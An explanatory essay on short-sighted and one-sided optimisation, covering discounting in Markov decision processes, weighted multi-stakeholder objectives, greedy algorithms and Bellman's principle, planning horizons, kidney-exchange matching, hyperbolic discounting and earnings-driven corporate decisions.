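# Trade-offs across time and between stakeholders in AI decision-making

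## What is local optimisation, and what does it leave out?

Local optimisation means choosing the option that scores best when only some of the consequences are counted, such as those for the next step, the near term or one party. A patient who skips the dentist to avoid an unpleasant half hour optimises locally in time. A factory owner who saves money by letting waste run into a river optimises locally among people, since the owner keeps the savings and other people get the dirty water. Either decision may be correct by the measure the decider used, in which case any fault lies in what that measure leaves out.

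Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all worked on this problem, mostly using different terms. The computer scientists' terms are the easiest to start from because they include a name and a symbol for each part of a decision.

### Decisions that follow one another

The usual mathematical model of a series of connected decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It is the basic model of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook, describes the MDP as a loop. At each step the agent, or decision-maker, observes the current state of its surroundings and picks an action. One step later it receives a reward, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state. The agent's policy gives the probability that it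 will choose each available action in each state. The textbook's *Introduction* identifies trial and error and delayed reward as the features that distinguish reinforcement learning. Rewards can be delayed because an action can affect the next situation and, through it, every reward that follows.

One of their examples is a robot that collects empty drinks cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, return to base and recharge. Searching finds more cans than waiting but drains the battery. Each can earns the robot 1 point, and it loses 3 points if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A robot that considered only the next reward would never recharge, because recharging earns nothing and waiting brings in at least the occasional can. If it also counted later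 rewards, it would often give up a step's cans to recharge, because a full battery lets it search without risk.

"Markovian" means depending only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the description of the state rather than on the world. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If the robot's battery wore out a little with every rescue, "high or low" would no longer be an adequate description, and the state would have to include a count of rescues.

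The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its rewards with later ones scaled down:

$$G = r(0) + \gamma\, r(1) + \gamma^2\, r(2) + \dots$$

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by it. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps about 35 per cent of its weight; at 0.99, it keeps about 90 per cent. Sutton and Barto call γ the "discount rate", but economists use that term for the yearly percentage by which a later benefit's weight falls. A discount rate of 3 per cent in the economists' sense corresponds to a yearly discount factor of 0.97.

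The textbook's reason for discounting is partly technical. In a task with no end, the plain sum of rewards could be infinite. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), or 10. The discount factor also sets the agent's horizon, which is how far ahead consequences count in practice. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". Myopia would do no harm if each action affected only the immediate reward.

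The value of a state is the return an agent can expect from that state onwards under its policy, and it may be higher or lower than the immediate reward. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an agent that moves at random on a small grid, with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for bumping into the edge. One square gives a reward of 10 but has a value of only 8.8, because it sends the agent to a spot where it will probably hit the edge. Another gives a reward of 5 but has a value of 5.3, because it sends the agent to a spot from which it has a fair chance of reaching a rewarding square again.

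### Adding the other parties

An ordinary MDP has one stream of rewards. Most decisions that matter have several stakeholders, people whose interests the decision affects whether or not they have a say in it, and each of them has a stream of their own. A single formula can cover both dimensions:

$$V = \sum_i w_i \sum_t \gamma_i^{\,t}\, r_i(t)$$

The letter *i* numbers the parties, and *t* counts steps from the present, starting at 0. The term r_i(t) is how well or badly things go for party *i* at time *t*. The discount factor γ_i, raised to the power *t*, shrinks that amount more the further off it is. It has a subscript because some parties may be more patient than others. The inner sum adds up one party's discounted amounts over time. The weight w_i is how much that party counts, and the outer sum adds the parties' weighted totals to give V. Where the outcome is uncertain, V is an expected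 value.

Turning several objectives into one number in this way is called scalarisation. The formula also keeps the relative weight of two future dates the same as they draw nearer. People, by contrast, often plan one thing for a later date and then prefer another when the date comes, even though they have learned nothing new. This pattern is called time inconsistency.

Both kinds of local optimisation delete terms from the objective. A myopic agent sets γ to 0, which removes every time step after the first, and a one-sided agent removes every party but one by setting w to 0 for the others.

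Suppose a decider must choose between two actions with these effects:

| | Decider, now | Decider, later | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action X | 10 | −4 | −8 |
| Action Y | 6 | 5 | 2 |

This example sets every weight and discount factor in use to 1. On the first column alone, X scores 10 and Y scores 6, so X is ahead by 4. Adding the later period changes the totals to 6 for X and 11 for Y, which puts Y ahead by 5. Adding the effects on others changes them to −2 and 13, which puts Y ahead by 15.

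For intermediate cases, let γ be the decider's discount factor and *w* the weight on others, and suppose the effects on others arrive immediately. X then scores 10 − 4γ − 8*w* and Y scores 6 + 5γ + 2*w*, so X scores higher only if 9γ + 10*w* is less than 4. A decider with no regard for others still picks Y if γ is above 4/9 (about 0.44), and one with no regard for the later period picks Y if *w* is above 0.4.

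Correcting either omission is enough here, but only because of the numbers. Looking further ahead does not by itself account for effects on others. If Y's effect on others were −20 instead of 2, a far-sighted decider that counts only itself would still prefer Y, 11 to 6, although the full total would favour X, −2 to −9.

### Where time and parties part company

The formula handles time and parties in the same way, with a sum and a set of weights for each. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, calls them "parallel distributional dimensions" because a decision distributes benefits and harms across both dates and lives. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick saw that this parallel could be a problem for egoists. If an egoist asks why he should give up his own happiness for another person's, he can also be asked why he should give up a present pleasure for a greater one in his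 own future.

The parallel between time and stakeholders is limited, because time has a direction and stakeholders have no such order. Present choices change which choices exist later. For example, once a search has drained the robot's battery from high to low, the robot can no longer search without risk on the next step. Much of the difficulty with trade-offs across time is therefore in predicting the effects of present choices. Conflicts between stakeholders can remain even when everyone predicts correctly, as when two farmers need the same water.

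Trade-offs across time also differ from trade-offs between people in who is compensated. Brink sets out the traditional case for giving equal concern to all parts of one's life, which rests on compensation because the person who endures the dentist today is the one who has sound teeth next year. Nothing guarantees this when one person bears a burden for another. John Rawls turned this point into an objection to utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise everyone's total welfare, charging that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick added that someone who makes a sacrifice for another's sake gets no outweighing good in return, and has no other life in which to get it.

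Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that the person in need is also a separate individual with only one life. They argue that demanding compensation for every loss assumes that other people's interests give us no reason to accept a loss, and hardly anyone who supports taxing the rich to help the poor believes that. The reply seems right, but it shows only that uncompensated trade-offs between people can be legitimate, not that they are as easy to justify as a trip to the dentist. The weights w_i still need a defence that an individual's concern for her own next year does not.

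Brink considers whether the same doubt arises within a single life, since the self who makes a sacrifice and the self who benefits are different stages of that life. He answers that a momentary stage is too short for compensation to make sense, and that longer stages overlap so much that there is no settled way to say which of them lost. This answer does not help when the later benefit goes to someone not yet born, because the trade-off is then between people as well as across time.

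The total V also depends on the units used for each party's rewards. Multiplying all of one party's rewards by ten leaves that party's preferences unchanged, but shifts V as if the party's weight had grown tenfold. The weight w_i therefore both converts units and expresses how much the party matters, and nobody can separate the two just by observing what people choose. Economists have argued over this for most of a century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* says that John Hicks, Nicholas Kaldor and others stopped basing judgments about social welfare on comparisons of utility between people, which left them with little beyond the Pareto principle.

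Under the Pareto principle, a change is an improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no party can become better off without another becoming worse off. This test is attractive because it needs no weights or common unit. But most public policies hurt somebody, and in those cases it gives no ranking. It also doesn't account for distribution. If one person owns everything and would be worse off for losing any part of it, the allocation is Pareto efficient.

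Kaldor tried to extend the Pareto test by approving any change whose winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that if the winners do pay, the ordinary Pareto test is enough, and if they don't, the losers get little comfort from knowing that they could have been paid.

Actions X and Y show how a Pareto judgment can depend on the time horizon. If the decider's welfare means only present welfare, X is better for the decider (10 to 6) and Y is better for the others (2 to −8), so the Pareto principle cannot rank them. If the later period is included, Y is better for both the decider (11 to 6) and the others (2 to −8). The apparent conflict of interest came from ignoring the decider's later welfare, and resolving it requires no judgment about how much anyone's welfare is worth. With the altered Y, which imposes a loss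 of 20 on others, the conflict is real and can be resolved only by weighting the decider's welfare against theirs.

One argument for the weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who proved in 1955 that if a planner maximises expected social welfare and respects individuals' preferences between risky prospects, social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem does not supply the weights. A sum also leaves out how welfare is distributed between people and over time. Ten units for one person and none for another give the same total as five each. A life that goes from misery to happiness can have the same total as one that goes from happiness to misery, though some philosophers think the first is better.

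### A short horizon and a wrong objective

A longer horizon fixes only one kind of fault. Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward a chess program only for winning. If the designer also rewards it for taking pieces, the program may find ways to take them even when that loses the game. The fault is then in the reward r, not the discount factor γ. Even if the program already planned twenty moves ahead, a longer horizon would make it better at capturing pieces but not at winning. A program with the right reward (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for everything else) could still fail because its horizon was too short. If it looked only two moves ahead, every move would score 0 until the game was nearly over, and it would have no basis for choosing between them. One way to tell the faults apart is to extend the horizon and see whether play improves.

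Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences to train a language model, because nobody can write down the right reward for a good answer to an arbitrary question as they can for chess. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow users' questions. They then collect people's judgments of which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and train a second model, the reward model, on those judgments. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the standard version, in which the predicted probability that people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)),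 where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 1 point gives about 73 per cent. The score applies to the whole response rather than to each word. RLHF is now one of several stages of training, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

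Lambert describes the reward signal in RLHF as "at best a proxy objective", and it can introduce both faults. If the reward model inaccurately predicts what people want, the language model is trained on the wrong objective. Even if the reward model accurately reflects people's judgments, it may have a short horizon, because people who compare two responses on the spot can see how they read but have not yet experienced the results of following them.

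## When is a short-sighted choice good enough, and when does it fail?

A greedy choice is the option that scores highest at the current step, picked without simulating what follows. For some problems, a series of greedy choices always reaches the best overall result, and for others it always comes fairly close.

### Where greedy choice works

Suppose an engineer has to link a set of towns with as little cable as possible. Mathematicians call this the minimum spanning tree problem, and a greedy method solves it. The engineer lays the shortest cable available, then the next shortest, and so on, skipping any cable whose two ends are already connected. This works because any plan that leaves out one of the engineer's cables must connect the towns at its two ends by another route, and some cable on that route must be at least as long as the missing one. Replacing that cable with the missing one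 keeps every town connected and never adds length, so no greedy step rules out the best result.

A weaker guarantee covers a larger family of problems. Say a health authority can open k clinics and wants as many residents as possible to live near one. The problem is "monotone" because an extra clinic never reduces the number of residents covered. It is also "submodular" because an extra clinic adds less when more are already open, since some of the people near it already have one. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that picking the best remaining site each time achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the optimum.

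The guarantee holds because each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the gap between the current coverage and the best possible coverage. Adding all k sites of the best plan would close the whole gap, so with diminishing returns at least one of those sites must close 1/k of it by itself, and the greedy pick does at least as well. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is 25 per cent for two clinics and rises towards 1/e (about 37 per cent) as k grows. This is a worst-case bound, and greedy choice often does better.

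Neither guarantee applies to a shopkeeper who has to give 6 in change using as few coins as possible, with coins of 1, 3 and 4. Taking the largest coin that fits at each step gives 4, 1 and 1, which is one more coin than two 3s. The same rule always gives the fewest coins with American coins of 1, 5, 10 and 25 cents, so a small detail of the problem can determine whether a short-sighted choice works.

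### Putting the future into the score

The American mathematician Richard Bellman worked out in the 1950s how to avoid the shopkeeper's mistake. His principle of optimality holds that, whatever the first decision is, the decisions after it must be the best ones for the situation it creates. A planner can therefore solve the small problems first and use their answers to solve the larger ones. For the coins, the answers build up like this:

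| Amount still to pay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest coins | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

To fill in the last column, the shopkeeper compares the three possible first coins. A 4 leaves 2 to pay, for a total of 1 + 2 = 3 coins. A 1 leaves 5 to pay, also for a total of 3 coins. A 3 leaves 3 to pay, for a total of 1 + 1 = 2 coins, so the 3 is the right first coin.

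The shopkeeper still decides one coin at a time and still takes the coin with the best score, but the score now includes the cost of finishing the job. In a Markov decision process, the corresponding score for taking action *a* in state *s* is

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

Here r(s,a) is the expected immediate reward, P(s′ | s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′, and V(s′) is the value of that state if the agent acts optimally from then on. An agent that always picks the action with the highest Q makes one-step choices that are globally optimal. When a one-step choice fails, the fault is in the score, not in deciding one step at a time. So producing an answer one word or word-piece at a time does not by itself make a language model short-sighted. The hard part is finding V. It takes seven small sums for the coins, but nobody can calculate it exactly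 for chess, and outside games the probabilities are usually unknown too.

The right score also depends on how much the agent discounts. Suppose it must choose between a reward of 10 now and a reward of 30 after five steps. The later reward is worth 30γ⁵ today, which is more than 10 if γ is above about 0.80. At γ = 0.7 it is worth only about 5, so the agent takes the 10. At γ = 0.9 it is worth about 17.7, so the agent waits. Both choices follow Bellman's rule, which finds the best action for a given γ but does not determine which γ an agent should have.

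### Irreversible moves, untried options and local peaks

Short-sighted scores do the most damage when a mistake is permanent. Suppose a landowner can fell an old wood for timber worth 10. Left standing, the wood is worth 20 if a rare species lives there, which has a 40 per cent chance, and nothing otherwise. That averages 8, so felling looks better. But a survey next year will settle whether the species is there. If the landowner waits, she can keep the wood if the species is found and fell it if not. Waiting is therefore worth 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14, or 12.6 with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The comparison of 10 with 8 left out the value of being able to choose after the survey, which would matter much less if she could put the trees back.

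An agent can also go wrong by never trying the better option. For example, suppose a diner rates lunch at her usual café at 5, and a new café has a 30 per cent chance of rating 10 every time and otherwise rates 0. The new café averages 3, so a diner who thinks only about today's lunch never tries it. A diner who plans for several lunches can try it once and go back to the old café if it disappoints. Her first lunch is then worth 3 on average, and each later one is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5. Compared with staying at the old café, her expected total is lower over two lunches (9.5 against 10) but higher over three (16 against 15) and over ten (61.5 against 50). The short-sighted diner doesn't discover her mistake, because she never collects the evidence that would correct it.

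In 1991, the organisational scholar James March made this problem well known as a conflict between exploration (searching and experimenting) and exploitation (refining what already works). He argued that exploitation tends to crowd out exploration because its returns come sooner and are more certain.

Short-sighted choices can also run into difficulty when improvements come only in combination. Levinthal (1997), in *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, modelled organisations as bundles of attributes whose effects on performance interact. If each possible form of an organisation is a point on a map and its performance is the height of the ground, these interactions make the ground rugged, with several peaks. An organisation that climbs from where it stands reaches a peak, but its starting position influences which one, so its form at founding has a lasting effect on its later form.

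In an invented example, a shop earns 6 a year with cheap goods and self-service, 10 with luxury goods and full service, and 3 with either mixture. A cheap shop that changes one thing at a time, and keeps only changes that raise its earnings, stays at 6. If it knew that the luxury combination earned 10, it would need only a little patience to switch, because one year at 3 followed by 10 a year beats a steady 6 for any γ above 3/7, or about 0.43. If goods and service contributed to earnings independently, changing one thing at a time would lead to the best combination. Real firms can escape this trap more easily, since they can change several things at once or copy a competitor that has already switched.

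### When planning less far ahead does better

Even with accurate forecasts, there is often a point beyond which looking further ahead changes nothing. *How long is long enough?* (2024) defines this point for energy storage, where an operator must decide when to charge and discharge. A planning horizon is a "forecast horizon" if the decisions it recommends for the first stretch, such as the next 24 hours, remain optimal whatever prices turn out to be after the horizon ends. For example, if the battery is sure to be empty at midnight under any sensible plan, later prices don't affect what the operator should do before midnight. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design* (2026) uses a looser test, the "effective planning horizon", beyond which more information about the future adds no profit.

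Looking further ahead can make decisions worse when the forecast is inaccurate. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) separated two discount factors that most work treats as one. The evaluation discount factor is part of the problem and is used to measure how well the agent does. The guidance discount factor is a setting of the planning method, which the designer can make lower than the evaluation discount factor.

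One experiment used 1,000 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and set the evaluation discount factor at 0.99. The planner had to estimate the rewards and transition probabilities from records of random behaviour, in sets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 runs of ten steps each. For each set, it computed the best plan at guidance discount factors from 0 to 0.99. The experiment then measured how much worse each plan did than the optimal plan in the true problem.

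In a typical problem, the loss was lowest with an intermediate guidance discount factor. Very short-sighted plans did badly, and so did plans that used the true discount factor of 0.99. More data lowered the loss and raised the best guidance discount factor, but even with 50 runs the best factor averaged below 0.7.

They attribute this to overfitting, in which a method fits the noise in its data instead of the underlying pattern. At γ = 0 only immediate rewards matter, so if those are known and there are no ties, exactly one policy can be optimal, whatever the transition probabilities. As γ rises, more policies could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities, so a planner with poor estimates has more ways to choose a wrong one. When γ is close enough to 1, at least 2⁸ = 256 of the 1,024 possible policies in a problem of this size could be optimal.

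Jiang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the loss, for the case where the rewards are known and the planner has *n* observations of every action in every state:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max} + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. The first term accounts for the loss from short-sightedness and falls to zero as γ approaches γ_eval. The second accounts for the loss from an inaccurate model, which grows with γ and shrinks with more data. The formula explains the U shape but is a poor guide to its size. With γ_eval at 0.99 and γ at 0.5, the first term alone is 98 times R_max,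 while no policy could earn more than 100 times R_max in total.

The pattern also appeared when the rules of the problem were known but too complex to search fully. Jiang and colleagues ran UCT, a planning method that simulates many possible futures from the current state, on a standard test problem whose episodes usually last hundreds of steps. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated futures per decision, planning to an intermediate depth always earned the most, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

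Randomly generated problems may make short horizons look better than they are, since a reward is available at almost every step and few of the problems demand a long unrewarded effort. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) shows that even with an accurate model, how much a shallow plan loses depends on the structure of the problem. But short horizons have also done well in some more demanding settings. *HaM-World* (2026) tested a planner on four simulated control tasks, using a model of the world learned from experience. The researchers kept the model the same and varied only the number of steps the planner simulated. The best number was between 6 and 14 on every task. When they raised it from the usual 6 to 20, performance improved on one task and fell by 8.8 to 85.8 per cent on the other three, while planning took three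 to five times as much computation.

Errors compound because each simulated step starts from the result of the last. If every step has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a 6-step chain is entirely right about 74 per cent of the time and a 20-step chain only about 36 per cent. The planner in *HaM-World* limits this compounding by observing the real situation and replanning after every step. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) instead proposes estimating how wrong the model is around each state and planning further ahead only where it is reliable.

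In the 2015 experiments, the agent was still judged by rewards discounted at 0.99, and planning with a lower γ was a way to get more of those rewards, so the results are not a reason to care less about the future. As the model improves, there is less reason to plan with a lower γ.

### Kidney exchange

Many people who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate one but is not a medical match. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, either in a closed loop or in a chain that begins with a donor who asks for nothing in return. Exchanges typically work myopically, with each matching run looking for the best set of transplants among the people in the pool at the time.

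Maximizing the number of transplants in each matching run can waste donors. By blood type, a type O donor can give to anyone, but a type O patient can receive only from a type O donor. If today's run gives an O kidney to an AB patient, who could have taken a kidney of any type, an O patient who arrives next week may find no match, and today's transplant count won't reflect that loss.

Dickerson, Procaccia and Sandholm (2012), in *Dynamic Matching via Weighted Myopia with Application to Kidney Exchange*, dealt with this by changing the score. They gave each type of participant a "potential", which estimates how useful that participant would be if saved for later, and subtracted it from the value of a match today. In simulations this matched more patients than the usual myopic method. Dickerson and Sandholm (2015) developed the idea in *FutureMatch*, where the score for a possible transplant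 is

$$w' = w\,(1 - P_d - P_p)$$

with *w* its value today, and P_d and P_p the potentials of the donor and patient. Suppose two possible transplants are each worth 1 today, and one would use an O donor with a potential of 0.5 while the other would use a B donor with a potential of 0.1. If the patients' potentials are 0, the scores are 0.5 and 0.9, and the exchange prefers to use the B donor. If the potentials in a proposed swap are high enough, its total score turns negative and the exchange leaves it for a later run. This is Bellman's remedy in an approximate form, since the exchange still optimises one run at a time.

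Medical experts choose the goal, such as making transplanted kidneys last as long as possible. FutureMatch then estimates the value of each match from records of American living-donor transplants since 1987. A program sets the potentials by choosing trial values, simulating the exchange over time, checking the result against the goal and repeating the process with new values.

Webster (2018), in lecture slides on FutureMatch, describes tests covering 24 weekly matching runs, with 140 random pools for each setting drawn from the data of the organisation that runs the American transplant system. In pools of 500, FutureMatch produced a median of three more matches than the myopic baseline. That gain is statistically significant but small, and it cannot be attributed to foresight alone, because FutureMatch also allowed for the chance that a planned transplant would fall through, which the baseline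 ignored. Only 7 to 12 per cent of planned transplants go ahead, according to AIhub's *AAAI2023 invited talk Tuomas Sandholm on organ exchanges* (2023), so this allowance matters a great deal in practice.

Allocating donor hearts is also a matching problem in which patients and organs arrive over time. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) applies learned potentials to it.

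An exchange could take later patients into account by waiting for a larger pool before matching anyone. American kidney registries have instead moved towards more frequent match runs, and Ashlagi, Bingaman and colleagues (2017), in *Effect of match-run frequencies on the number of transplants and waiting times*, examined the concern that this reduces the number of transplants. In the mathematical model in *Efficient Dynamic Barter Exchange* (2017), holding people back to build up the pool increases average waiting time. The model assumes that every participant is equally easy to match, so it has no equivalent of the O donor whom an exchange might want to save. Its result counts against making everyone wait, but not against potentials, because an exchange can run every day and still keep an O donor for a patient who needs one.

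## Why do people and organisations favour the near term?

A planner with poor forecasts may do better with a short horizon, but people often take a smaller, earlier reward even when they know exactly how large the later one would be. This is partly because of the way people discount delayed rewards, and partly because organisations and markets can reward short-sighted choices, even by people who are otherwise patient.

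### A preference that reverses

The discounting described so far multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor γ for every step of delay. Psychologists who studied animals, and later people, found that a different curve fitted their choices better. This is hyperbolic discounting:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

V is the present value of a reward of size A that arrives after a delay D, and k measures impatience. If k is 0.1 per day and a woman can have 50 now or 100 in 15 days, the 50 is worth 50 to her and the 100 is worth 100/2.5 = 40, so she takes the 50. If both rewards are delayed by another 30 days, the 50 is worth 50/4 = 12.5 and the 100 is worth 100/5.5 = 18.2, so she plans to wait for the 100. But if she can choose again when the 30 days are up, she will take the 50. Her preference switches when the 50 is five days away and both rewards are worth 33.3.

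The switch occurs because the curve is steep at first and then flattens. An extra day's delay cuts a reward's value by 9 per cent if the reward was due today, but by only 2.4 per cent if it was due in 30 days. With a constant γ, the 100 is always worth 2γ¹⁵ times as much as the 50, however far off the two rewards are. A person's choice therefore never switches, and they wait for the 100 only if their daily γ is above about 0.955.

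The woman in the example is time-inconsistent because she dropped her plan without learning anything new. Procrastination follows the same pattern. People put a task off until tomorrow, then put it off again when tomorrow comes (Shefrin, 2025).

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, worked out which kinds of discounting lead people to change their plans as time passes. He distinguished the date of a pleasure from how far away it is. A man may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason carries the same weight all year. But if the champagne matters more to him because the day is getting closer, his plans can change.

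Strotz proved that plans remain stable only if the discount rate is constant. Let λ(D) be the weight of a benefit D years away. In 1956, someone dividing spending between 1957 and 1958 compares λ(1) with λ(2). In 1957, the same person compares λ(0) with λ(1). The plan remains stable only if λ(2)/λ(1) equals λ(1)/λ(0). For this to hold every year, the weight must shrink by the same factor γ with each year of delay, so λ(D) = γ^D.

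He saw nothing "patently irrational" in preferences that change like this, provided that the person allows for it. Someone who doesn't foresee the change ends up a spendthrift, but a person who expects it can restrict her own later options or settle for the best plan that she will actually carry out.

### Present bias and commitment

Most behavioural economists, who study how people actually make decisions, use a simpler version of the curve, which Laibson (1997) applied to saving in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, and later ones have weights of βγ, βγ², βγ³ and so on, where β is between 0 and 1. (Laibson writes δ for γ.) If β is 0.6 and γ is 0.99, the first four weights are 1, 0.594, 0.588 and 0.582. The first step of delay reduces a reward's value by 41 per cent, and each later step reduces it by 1 per cent. This extra weight on the present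 is called present bias.

A person with these weights prefers 10 now to 15 at the next step, because the later reward is worth only 8.9 to her now. If both rewards are delayed by one more step, they are worth 5.9 and 8.8, and she prefers the 15. Unlike in hyperbolic discounting, her preference changes only when the smaller reward becomes immediate. Groups can show the same bias because their members differ in patience, even if no individual member has the bias.

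Bellman's method does not directly apply to such a person, because it assumes that later decisions will be best by the planner's present standard. Laibson instead models the person as a series of selves, one for each period, who each choose while anticipating what the later selves will do.

A person who expects her later self to overrule her plans has a reason to use a commitment device, an arrangement that removes or penalises some of her later options. In Laibson's model, the device is an asset that takes one period to sell, so she cannot spend the money on impulse. Houses and pension plans with penalties for early withdrawal work similarly. At the end of 1994, American households held $28.5 trillion in domestic assets, more than two-thirds of which was hard to cash in quickly. This is weak evidence that people want commitment, since they also buy houses to live in and pensions for the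 tax relief. A better example is Strotz, who chose to have his annual salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, even though he could have earned interest by being paid sooner.

Laibson explains why people can't use a contract to force themselves to save. American courts compensate the injured party for a broken contract, but they generally refuse to enforce penalties larger than the loss. A firm that had agreed to collect someone's savings would lose nothing if she failed to pay, so it couldn't force her to. Laibson's model also implies that easier access to cash can leave people worse off by removing a restraint they relied on. He suggests that new financial products might explain part of the fall in American saving.

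### Choices over money in 61 countries

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, gave 13,629 people in 61 countries the same kinds of choice. The first was between about 10 per cent of the country's average monthly household income now and 110 per cent of that sum in a year. For Americans, this meant $500 now or $550 in a year. If people chose the $500, the survey raised the later sum to $600 and then, if they still refused, to $750. If they chose to wait, it lowered the later sum, to as little as $505. Further questions covered payments, larger sums and later dates. Each person received a score from 0 (most patient) to 19 (least patient).

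The average score was 10.3, and national averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries accounted for at most 20 per cent of the variation, so most of it was between people in the same country. The survey also tested for five patterns that a constant discount rate cannot explain, and 54 per cent of people showed at least one. A minority showed present bias, which meant choosing $500 now over $550 in a year, but $550 in two years over $500 in one. The most common pattern, at 40.1 per cent, was discounting gains more heavily than losses.

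People were less patient in countries with more inequality, and much less patient where inflation was very high. A person's income relative to the national median did not predict how patient they were. According to *Cultural Differences in Investing in Others and in the Future*, an earlier survey of students in 45 countries found little or no link between patience and income or inflation, but its non-Western participants were all students of economics or business.

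These answers show how people choose, but they don't show that impatient people are mistaken. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each day that a promised reward falls through. A reward of 100 in 15 days is then worth 46 on average, so even a perfectly patient person should take 50 now. A constant, known risk like this has the same effect as a constant γ and causes no preference reversals. But if people don't know how large the risk is, their discounting can reasonably be hyperbolic.

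Distrust can also look like present bias. Someone who thinks any promised payment has a 40 per cent chance of never arriving, whatever the delay, will value it at 0.6 of its amount. She will prefer 10 now to 15 later, which she values at 9. If both payments are in the future, she will prefer the later 15 to the earlier 10, because she values them at 9 and 6. These are the same choices the present-biased person above makes, but they involve no impatience. If the 10 then arrives and she keeps it instead of waiting for the 15, she isn't being time-inconsistent, because she now knows that the 10 has arrived, while the 15 still might not.

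Shortage of money has a similar effect. A person with a debt at 20 per cent interest can use $500 now to cancel what would be $600 in a year, so she is right to prefer it to $550 in a year. With inflation at 50 per cent, $550 in a year buys only what $367 buys today. Ruggeri and colleagues describe impatience in such conditions as rational. They also found that, among 15,568 Americans who received stimulus payments in 2020, people on low incomes spent more than 23 times their usual amount just after the money came, and people on middle and high incomes about 10 times theirs. Apart from those few days, the three groups' spending relative to their usual amounts followed almost the same pattern.

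The debt example points to a flaw in the measure. People don't have to spend money on the day they receive it. They can save it or borrow against it, so a choice between two payments may reveal their interest rate instead of their patience. Rewards that people consume immediately avoid this problem. *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting* (Laibson, 2010) uses the example of a choice between a 15-minute massage now and a 20-minute one in an hour, and then the same choice made a week ahead. Interest rates can't explain why someone would take the short massage today but book the long one for next week.

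The 61-country survey still supports the finding that a preference for earlier money is common everywhere and stronger in hard conditions. It is weaker evidence of time inconsistency, because the choices were hypothetical and participants were not asked again a year later to see whether they had changed their minds. Stronger evidence comes from people who choose to lock away their own money, because those who are impatient only because of risk and debt would gain nothing by doing so.

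### Earnings targets

Company managers can sacrifice long-term value without being impatient. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. Of those surveyed, 78 per cent said they would give up economic value to smooth reported earnings. If their company looked likely to miss its quarterly earnings target, 79.9 per cent said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3 per cent said they would delay a new project even at a small cost in value.

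One question concerned a project that would return 16 per cent, at a company whose cost of capital was 12 per cent. The project was no riskier than the company's usual business, but it would lower this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share. Analysts expected earnings of $1.90 a share.

| Earnings without the project | Earnings with it | Average chance of taking it |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
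| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is equally good in every row, so doubts about its profitability cannot explain the 21-point drop when accepting it makes the company miss its target. This makes the executives' choice harder to excuse than a preference for $500 now. In the last row, where the target was already out of reach, Graham and colleagues had expected more executives to accept the project, but fewer did.

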